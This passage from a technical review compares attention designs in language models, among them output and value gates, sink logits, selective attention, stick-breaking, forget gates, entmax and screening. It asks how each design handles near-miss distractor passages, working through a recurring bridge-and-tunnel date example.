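*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) examines why gated models form weaker sinks. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so during training its value vector receives a gradient from each of them. A nearly closed gate blocks both the head's output and this gradient. In a 410-million-parameter model without gates, the first token's value gradient was about 25 times the average for other tokens. In a gated version, it was 5.7 times the average, and the first token's share of attention was 1.3% instead of 8.4%.

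Letting a head write nothing explains only part of the drop in perplexity. The gate that couldn't fall below 0.5 still gave nearly half of the improvement. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two-thirds of the full gain, even though rescaling makes it harder for a head to write nothing. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to nonlinearity. The value and output matrices combine into a single linear map unless there is a nonlinear operation between them, which lets the head compute more than that map can.

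### The gain on long texts

The gated models gained over 10 points on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests. This gain appeared only after Qiu and colleagues had trained the models on sequences of 32,000 tokens and then extended the limit to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that adjusts the rotary position encoding.

| Context length (tokens) | Before extension: standard / gated | After extension: standard / gated |
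|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 / 90.6 | 82.9 / 88.1 |
| 8,000 | 85.9 / 87.1 | 71.5 / 80.0 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 / 84.6 | 61.2 / 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 / 79.8 | 37.9 / 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | 37.5 / 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | 31.7 / 58.8 |

Before the extension, the gated model scored at most 1.7 points higher than the standard model, and only 0.3 points higher at 32,000 tokens. Afterwards the gap at 32,000 tokens was 35 points, almost entirely because the extension lowered the standard model's score so much. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the changed position encoding. If the gate had mainly helped the models ignore irrelevant text, it should have made a clear difference at 32,000 tokens before the extension too.

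### Which models use it

According to the conference abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the output gate. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another open model, describes a gate with one number per head. *Motif 3* describes a gate with one number per component. The model computes this gate from the compressed vector it also uses for its queries.

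The Qwen models use the output gate in only some of their layers. According to Sebastian Raschka's explanatory article *Gated Attention*, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one layer of gated softmax attention, so 12 of its 48 layers use gated attention. *TokenGate* (2026) describes the same pattern in the newer Qwen3.5-2B. The DeltaNet layers keep a running summary of fixed size and have no attention weights, so comparing these models with older transformers can't isolate the output gate's effect on distraction.

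### How an output gate differs from a sink logit

*Step 3.5 Flash* includes a derivation that connects the two designs. Let Z be the sum of the exponentiated scores and g the input to a head's sigmoid. Since σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), the gated output is

σ(g) Σⱼ (exp(sⱼ) / Z) vⱼ = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / (Z + e⁻ᵍ Z)

The gate acts like a sink whose term in the denominator is e⁻ᵍZ. This term grows in proportion to Z, so a longer prompt can't outweigh it. If g is −3, the head writes about 5% of its ungated output whether it reads 100 tokens or 10,000.

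A sink logit has a different advantage, because its share of attention depends on how well the text matches the query. If someone deletes both Harlow passages, no year scores highly and the sink takes more of the attention. The output gate depends on the residual stream at the reading position before this head has read anything, so it would stay as open as before unless an earlier layer had already recorded there that the passages were missing.

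### Why neither kind of gate picks out passage A

Suppose a head in the Harlow question gives 0.72 of its attention to "1931", 0.27 to "1954" and 0.01 to "glaze". An output gate with one number per head, γ, changes the output to

γ (0.72 v₁₉₃₁ + 0.27 v₁₉₅₄ + 0.01 v_glaze)

If γ is 0.5, the two years' contributions become 0.36 and 0.135, in the same ratio as before. The gate acts after the head has mixed the passages, so it can't keep passage A and drop passage B. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out more generally that output gating gives less control over individual pairs of tokens because it doesn't change the attention weights.

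A gate with one number per component has slightly more freedom. If a head stored the dates of bridges in some components and those of tunnels in others, the gate could suppress the tunnel components when the question was about a bridge. But it would select by kind of content rather than by passage, so it would still let through the date of another bridge, such as Corby Bridge.

An output gate could also help by reducing the influence of an unreliable head relative to the others. Suppose one head favours 1954 by 2 because it doesn't encode the type of structure, while another favours 1931 by 1, so the model answers 1954. If the first head's gate falls to 0.25, its preference shrinks to 0.5 and the model answers 1931. This works only if the residual stream at the last position contains information that the first head is unreliable for this question.

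A value gate acts earlier, on each token's value before the head mixes them, so it can treat the two passages differently. However, it computes its setting at the token that the head reads. Both passages come before the question, so no information about the question can reach "1931" or "1954". The gate on "1954" must therefore have the same setting whether the question asks about the bridge or the tunnel. If it closed, the model would lose the answer to the tunnel question. Putting the question before the passages would solve this, because earlier layers could then carry the question's content to the years.

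### Noise inside a value vector

Wang argues that value gates supply two abilities that softmax attention lacks, abstention and "noise filtering". "Noise" here means traces of features that the head has no use for. The value at each token contains these traces because a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap. "Interference" is a clearer name for this noise, which is separate from attention on irrelevant passages. The value at "1931" can contain interference even if passage A is the only passage in the prompt.

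A short lemma shows what happens when a gate multiplies each value vⱼ by a number gⱼ:

Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ vⱼ = Z Σⱼ ãⱼ vⱼ, where Z = Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ and ãⱼ = aⱼ gⱼ / Z

Here Z is the share of attention left after gating, not the softmax denominator. The new weights ãⱼ sum to one, so the gate both redistributes attention among the tokens and shrinks the whole output by the factor Z. With gates of 0.9 on "1931", 0.5 on "1954" and 0.2 on "glaze", Z is 0.785 and the new weights are about 0.825, 0.172 and 0.003.

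Wang isolated the effect of redistribution by putting the same gate inside the softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one again. (Forget gates in some other models also act inside the softmax, on the attention scores.) During training the gate opened almost completely, with averages between 0.987 and 0.999, and any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The gate helped only when it could remove part of a value without giving the freed attention to other tokens.

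### Separating abstention from filtering

To measure the two abilities, Wang trained models of 10 million to 350 million parameters that differed only in their attention. A sink logit supplied abstention. For filtering, Wang used two kinds of value gate. The norm gate closes when a value vector is short, while the projection gate depends on the vector's direction:

norm gate: gⱼ = σ(8(‖vⱼ‖ / √d − τ))

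projection gate: gⱼ = σ(w · vⱼ + c)

Each head learns τ, w and c. The table shows how much each addition lowered the loss, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors. A 0.01 drop in loss means the correct next token is about 1% more likely on average.

| Parameters | Sink logit added to standard model | Norm gate added to sink-logit model | Projection gate added to sink-logit model |
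|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

At 10 million parameters, the norm gate gave no clear further benefit once the model had a sink logit. At 350 million, both gates added about as much as the sink logit had. Earlier studies used models of different sizes, which could explain why they disagreed about how gates help. But the sink logit's gains in the three largest runs were 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, so one run accounts for most of the average. The evidence that filtering becomes more valuable with size is stronger than the evidence that the two abilities are equally valuable at 350 million.

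Combining a gate with a sink logit improved the model slightly less than the sum of their separate gains. The overlap was 0.0024 to 0.0076 at the three smaller model sizes. This fits the lemma, because a value gate alone also lets a head partly abstain by shrinking its output. The projection gate didn't remove the first-token sink. At 124 million parameters, the first token received 7.1% of the attention, compared with 6.0% in the standard model, but the gate suppressed that token's value.

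The trained gates filtered mostly by the type of word. They closed furthest on line breaks, commas, full stops and words such as "the" and "and", and stayed more open for words such as "not" and "can". Token identity explained 77% to 81% of the variation in the gate values. A gate like this would probably treat "1931" and "1954" almost alike, since both are years.

### Adding interference on purpose

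Wang also tested whether the gates and sinks protect a model from interference. For each head, Wang took the shortest quarter of the value vectors in each text and added to each a vector pointing in the direction of another value vector from the same head, usually from a different text. The dose is the length of the added vector relative to the median length of the head's value vectors. The table shows how much these additions raised the loss in the 124-million-parameter models.

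| Model | Attention on altered values | Loss increase, dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 | Dose 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 19% | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

The sink logit has no filter, so it must have helped by reducing the attention on the altered values. The norm gate helped at the lowest dose shown even though its heads attended to those values more than the standard model's did, which suggests that it removed some of the interference. At higher doses it did worse than the standard model, because the added vectors made the short values long enough to pass the gate. With the projection gate, the loss rose far more when Wang added vectors along the direction the gate uses than when the vectors had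 a random direction.

The norm gate's failure is the result most relevant to near misses. "1954" is an ordinary year in a coherent sentence, so there is no reason to expect its value vector to be short. A gate that blocks short value vectors would let it through. These experiments trained each model only once and measured general text prediction, not question answering.

Wang repeated the injections in six Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At doses up to 0.8, vectors taken from another text did about 1.5 to 3 times as much damage as random vectors of the same length. Ordinary models are evidently sensitive to realistic interference. But Pythia has no gates or sink logits, so the experiment doesn't test those remedies at that scale.

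### A gate that uses both the question and the passage

No published study appears to have compared matched language models with and without an output gate on near-miss passages. The closest evidence comes from Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, who gave each passage a gate that depends on both the query and the passage's key. They multiplied the attention weight aⱼ by

gⱼ = 0.05 + 0.95 σ(ψ(q, kⱼ))

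where ψ is a small learned network, and didn't rescale the results to sum to one. Unlike a value gate, this gate can change when the question changes. Unlike an output gate, it acts before the passages mix.

They tested the design on HotpotQA, using RoBERTa, a small text encoder, to rank passages by whether they supported the answer. They gave the gate no relevance labels, but it learned to separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Over five training runs, the gate's value averaged 0.888 on supporting passages, 0.505 on hard distractors and 0.467 on random ones. In the Harlow example, gates of 0.888 and 0.505 would raise the right year's weight from 2.7 to 4.7 times the wrong year's.

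The gate barely changed the ranking. The system selected an unsupported passage in 22.2% of cases, compared with 22.7% when it was retrained with every gate fixed at 1. The ungated system may already have made most of the distinctions that the gate learned, in which case the gate would mainly have widened the lead of passages that already ranked first. The gate also can't separate the two years if their keys don't encode the type of structure.

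## Can attention learn to discard tokens before it reads them?

An output gate acts after a head has mixed the passages, and a value gate on a passage can't respond to a question that comes later. Several other designs change how a head divides its attention, so that some tokens get little or no weight. To help with the Harlow question, such a design has to discard "1954" and keep "1931". If the question were about the tunnel, it would have to do the opposite, so the choice must depend on the question.

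### Selective attention

In an ordinary layer, the word "Bridge" in the question can't change how much a later position attends to "1954". Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, made this possible by subtracting a table of penalties, F, from the query–key scores:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d − F) V

The layer computes the penalties as follows:

1. It takes the scores of one of its existing heads. The score S_kj between token k and an earlier token j becomes a penalty on token j.
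2. It sets negative penalties to zero, as well as penalties on the first token of the prompt and penalties by a token on itself.
3. For a head reading from position i, it adds up the penalties from all the tokens before i, so F_ij = Σ S_kj over k < i.
4. It subtracts the same penalties in every head of the layer.

In the earlier example, "1931" scored 5 and "1954" scored 4. If "Bridge" in the question puts a penalty of 3 on "1954", its score falls to 1, and the weight on "1931", the correct year, rises from 2.7 to 55 times the weight on "1954". So selective attention can help even when the question comes after the passages, as long as the word that distinguishes the passages comes before the position where the model forms the answer. The selecting head still has to distinguish bridges from tunnels, as an ordinary head would.

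However, the passages can also trigger penalties before the model reads the question. If the model treats passage B as an update to passage A, "1954" may put a penalty of 3 on "1931". That leaves "1931" with a score of 2 and "1954" with a score of 4, so the wrong year gets 7.4 times the weight. No later word can cancel the penalty, because the layer doesn't allow negative penalties. As with value gates, putting the question before the passages would avoid the problem.

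The design is best at handling updates, where a later value replaces an earlier one. In one test, small models read a series of assignments such as "y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5" and had to give the latest value of x. With 128 assignments to three variables, the selective model reached 100% accuracy within 1,000 training steps, when the standard model was at 26%. Both eventually reached 100%, but when Leviathan and colleagues reduced the number of possible values from 1,000 to two, the standard model's accuracy fell to 70% while the selective model's stayed at 100%. The old values of x resemble near misses, but the order of the text determines which value is right, whereas order is irrelevant in the Harlow prompt.

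The other results concern general text prediction. In models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, most of them trained on only 512 tokens of context, selective attention predicted text about as well as standard attention with twice as many heads. It also let the model delete heavily penalised tokens from memory. With a context of 2,048 tokens, a model with about 98 million parameters could match the standard model's loss using an eighth of the attention memory. Deleting tokens would be risky for the Harlow question, because the model might delete passage A before reading the question.

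### Stick-breaking attention

Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*, replaced softmax with a procedure that works backwards through the text:

1. The head converts each query–key score into a gate between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, gⱼ = σ(sⱼ).
2. It gives the nearest earlier token a share of the attention equal to that token's gate.
3. It passes what is left to the next token back, which gets its own gate's share of the remainder, and so on to the start of the prompt.

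The weight on token j is therefore

aⱼ = gⱼ × Π (1 − gₖ)

where the product runs over the tokens between j and the reading position. The weights can sum to less than one, so a head can also abstain.

Suppose the gate is 0.7 for "1931" and 0.6 for "1954", and the gates of all other tokens are zero.

| Order of passages | Weight on "1931" | Weight on "1954" | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
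| B, then A | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The right year has the higher gate in both cases, but passage order decides which year gets more weight. In the original Harlow prompt, passage B is nearer to the question, so "1954" gets more weight. To put "1931" ahead in that order, the gate on "1954" would have to be below 0.41. Even if the gate on "1931" were 1, the gate on "1954" would have to be below 0.5. A stick-breaking head therefore has to give a later near miss a negative score, whereas softmax only requires the right year to score higher than the wrong one.

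The gates depend on the question, because the head computes them from the query at the reading position. A head that can distinguish bridges from tunnels could therefore close the gate on "1954". If it can't, it will select the more recent year, whereas a softmax head would split its attention between both years.

Tan and colleagues say that preferring recent text protects against distraction, since an earlier token can't take attention from a later one, however high its score. They tested this on a task in which variables change value repeatedly and the model must recall the latest one. A two-layer softmax model handled up to 128 pairs of variables and values, and a stick-breaking model handled 192, the most they tried. In one example, the softmax head attended to a variable's first value and the stick-breaking head to its latest. As with selective attention, the task rewards the model for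 preferring the newer of two similar items.

Stick-breaking raised average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.5% in a model of about 1.2 billion parameters, and from 63.3% to 64.1% in one of about 3.5 billion. The smaller model, trained with a 4,096-token context, also did much better than its softmax counterpart on needle tests of up to 16,000 tokens. A slightly modified version with 28.6 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for each token, scored 69.6% on a different set of tasks, compared with 68.6% for softmax. The main drawback was slower training, which processed 29% fewer tokens per day.

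The larger stick-breaking model scored higher than the softmax model on the MMLU knowledge test, both with five worked examples in the prompt (52.9% against 49.1%) and with none (50.8% against 46.1%). Tan and colleagues had expected stick-breaking to help most when the prompt included examples, because the examples wouldn't distract the model. But the examples improved the softmax model's score more, so less distraction by the examples doesn't explain the stick-breaking model's advantage.

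Stick-breaking can also be vulnerable to diffuse noise. If every background token has a gate of 0.01, about 37% of the attention remains after 100 tokens but only 0.004% after 1,000. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports this failure in small models trained to recall one of eight pairs. With 4,096 pairs, three training runs had accuracies of 0.00, 0.23 and 0.09. Setting every gate below 0.1 to zero raised all three above 0.90, which confirms that many small gates had used up the attention. A threshold of 0.3 reduced accuracy considerably. Thresholding removes background text, but a token that nearly matches and has a gate of 0.6 would pass either threshold.

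### The Forgetting Transformer

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, kept softmax but made older tokens fade by an amount that depends on the text in between. At each token t, every head computes a forget gate

f_t = σ(w · x_t + b)

where x_t is the token's vector and w and b are learned. A head reading from position i then adds to the score of token j the logarithms of all the gates after j:

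sᵢⱼ + log f_{j+1} + … + log f_i

Each logarithm is zero or negative, so a score can fall but never rise as more text follows. A head can attend to the whole prompt when its gates are close to 1, but a single gate close to 0 suppresses nearly everything before that point.

In the Harlow prompt, the gates of all the tokens after passage B, including the question, lower both years' scores equally, so they can't change the ratio between the two years' weights. Only the gates from just after "1931" up to "1954" can change it, and they lower only the score of "1931", the right year. If the six tokens there have gates of 0.8, "1931" loses 1.3 points relative to "1954", and a lead of 5 to 4 becomes a deficit of 3.7 to 4.

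The forget gates therefore can't use the question to choose between the passages. The query–key scores still can, and some heads in the trained models had gates that decayed very little, so those heads could presumably still find passage A. But forgetting itself helps only if the near miss comes before the answer.

Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on about 48 billion tokens, using a basic design and an improved "Pro" design that also includes output gates. The forgetting models predicted long texts better than the standard ones and were nearly perfect on needle tests within the training length of 16,384 tokens. The paper's nearest test to one with distractor passages was a set of three question-answering tasks, including HotpotQA, that supply several documents. Scores are out of 100.

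| Design | HotpotQA: standard / forgetting | 2WikiMQA: standard / forgetting | MuSiQue: standard / forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9.4 / 13.0 | 21.3 / 21.6 | 4.3 / 5.3 |
| Pro | 19.6 / 15.3 | 22.7 / 25.4 | 6.1 / 6.5 |

The forget gate improved five of the six scores, but the Pro model lost more than four points on HotpotQA. The scores were low and the tests didn't control where the distractors appeared, so the results don't show whether forgetting made the models easier or harder to distract. The gate's advantage in text prediction also shrank as the models grew. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models can use long contexts better and so have less need to forget.

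### Erasing a newer token but keeping an older one

A forget gate can't remove passage B without also weakening the earlier passage A. *First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who types "cat", presses backspace and types "r". The result should be "car", so the head has to drop the "t" but keep the older "c" and "a".

Liu's design gives every token a level and tracks a second number, the field, which can rise and fall through the text. A token keeps its full score as long as the field never drops below its level. Otherwise the penalty is

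β × (the token's level − the lowest later value of the field)

where β is a learned strength. Unlike the penalties in selective attention, this one doesn't grow when the field stays low for longer.

Suppose "1931" has a level of 1, "1954" has a level of 2, and β is 4. If the question lowers the field to 1, "1954" loses 4 points and "1931" loses none, which is the right result. But for the tunnel question, any drop deep enough to penalise "1931" would penalise "1954" even more, because each year gets its level before the question arrives and the question controls only how far the field drops. A second head could assign the levels the other way round, since each head has its own field.

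Liu compared the designs in one-layer models with small heads. In one test, all the candidate tokens had the same key, and only the text after each one showed whether the head should keep it. Standard attention and the Forgetting Transformer failed in all 15 training runs at every size tested, while Liu's design succeeded in 11 to 13 runs and selective attention in 13 to 15. When two heads had to keep different tokens, Liu's design succeeded in 11 of 15 runs. Selective attention failed every time because its heads share one set of penalties.

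Candidates with identical keys are extreme near misses, so this test is closer to the Harlow problem than most. But the clues came from the text after each candidate, not from a question. Standard attention and the Forgetting Transformer also succeeded in every run when their heads were large enough. In a language model with 110 million parameters, Liu's design only matched the Forgetting Transformer's perplexity, but it was the only design to retrieve a hidden passkey perfectly at eight times the training length.

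### Exact zeros

The function α-entmax replaces softmax with a cut-off:

aⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ is the number that makes the weights sum to one, and tokens below it get a weight of exactly zero. As α approaches 1, the function becomes ordinary softmax.

With α = 1.5 and scores of 5 for "1931", 4 for "1954" and 0 for every background token, τ is about 1.59. The weights are 0.83 on the right year, 0.17 on the wrong one and zero on the background, whether there are 100 background tokens or 10,000. Any token that scores at least 2 points below the highest gets no weight. With α = 2, a gap of 1 is enough, so "1954" also drops to zero.

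The cut-off depends on the question, because it acts on the query–key scores, and it is not inherently biased toward recent text. But it can't correct the order of the scores. If "1954" scored 5 and the correct answer, "1931", scored 4, α = 2 would discard the answer, while softmax would leave it some weight. *Entropy-Generated Attention Beyond Softmax and Entmax* (2026) describes this as a trade-off. A function that never reaches zero keeps low-ranked candidates recoverable, but many such candidates can together take weight from the high-scoring ones.

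Gao and colleagues measured an average gap of 2 to 3 points between the gold passage and near misses, which suggests that a cut-off at α = 1.5 might remove many real near misses. However, their model learned its scores with softmax, and a model trained with entmax might learn smaller gaps.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* adds a version that adapts to length, called ASEntmax. It multiplies all the scores by

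δ + β(log n)^γ

before applying entmax, where n is the context length. Each head computes β and γ from the vector at the reading position, so the sharpness of its attention can change with the question. In the example with α = 1.5, a multiplier of 2 would widen the gap between the years from 1 to 2 and remove "1954".

The paper tested recall of key–value pairs in small models trained on 64 tokens, and needle retrieval in 420-million-parameter models trained on 2,048 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

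| Attention | Recall at 65,000 tokens | Simple needle test at 16,000 | Harder needle test at 4,000 | Harder needle test at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 26.7 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
| Entmax | 9.3 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | 95.3 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

Setting some attention weights to exactly zero wasn't enough by itself. On the recall task at 16,000 tokens, plain entmax scored 66.8%, below softmax's 80.2%. A model that kept only the 32 highest-scoring tokens fell to 6.2% at just four times the training length. The large gains came from combining the cut-off with scaling. The recall task includes many competing pairs, but only one contains the query's key, so it doesn't test candidates that match almost equally well.

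The position encoding in these models also makes half of the heads favour recent text by subtracting a penalty for distance. With entmax, this penalty sets a hard limit on how far back those heads can read. If the penalty is 0.1 per token, α is 1.5 and the two years match the question equally well, the older year gets no weight once it is 20 tokens behind the newer one. The other half of the heads have no penalty and could still read passage A.

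### A fixed standard of relevance

Entmax still judges each token against the others. Nakanishi (2026), in *Screening Is Enough*, proposes judging every token against a fixed standard. The head rescales queries and keys to length 1, so that their similarity s lies between −1 and 1, and gives each token a weight of

max(0, 1 − (1 − s) / r)²

where each head learns r. The weights don't have to sum to one. With r = 0.2, a similarity of 0.95 gives "1931" a weight of 0.56, and a similarity of 0.9 gives "1954" a weight of 0.25. Adding background text changes neither, and a similarity of 0.8 or less gives zero. Some heads also limit how far back they read, while others can read the whole text.

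Nakanishi trained 12 kinds of attention in the same 353-million-parameter model, including entmax, Scalable-Softmax and the Forgetting Transformer's attention. Only screening kept both low perplexity and reliable retrieval beyond the training length. The comparison is useful because the other settings were the same, but Nakanishi trained only one model per method and also designed screening.

The retrieval test listed letters with six-digit numbers, such as "A=967892", and asked for the number of one letter. The other entries had the same format as the answer, as near misses often do, but a head could reject them all by matching a single token, the letter in the question. If a head doesn't encode the type of structure, it can't separate the two Harlow years this way, and screening would keep or discard them together.

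### Question, order and near misses

The table compares the mechanism each design adds to attention. Every design except stick-breaking can favour recent text in some heads but not others.

| Design | Can the question choose which passage to discard? | Does it favour recent text? | Closest test to near-miss passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | Yes, but earlier text can discard a passage first | Partly, since penalties build up over time | Outdated values of a variable |
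| Stick-breaking | Yes | Strongly | Outdated values of a variable |
| Forgetting Transformer | No | Yes | Questions over several documents |
| First Passage Attention | Only within an order set before the question | Not necessarily | Candidates with identical keys |
| Entmax and ASEntmax | Yes | Only with a distance penalty | Recall among many pairs |
| Screening | Yes | Only in heads with a limited range | Recall among many pairs |

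None of these studies put a right passage and a near miss in the same prompt and varied how closely they matched the question. A simple version of that experiment would train the designs on the same data and test them on the Harlow passages in both orders. If the analysis above is right, stick-breaking and forgetting models should answer 1954 more often when passage B comes second, while an entmax model without distance penalties should be much less sensitive to the order. Moving the question to the front should help selective attention most, because the question could then influence which tokens the model discards.
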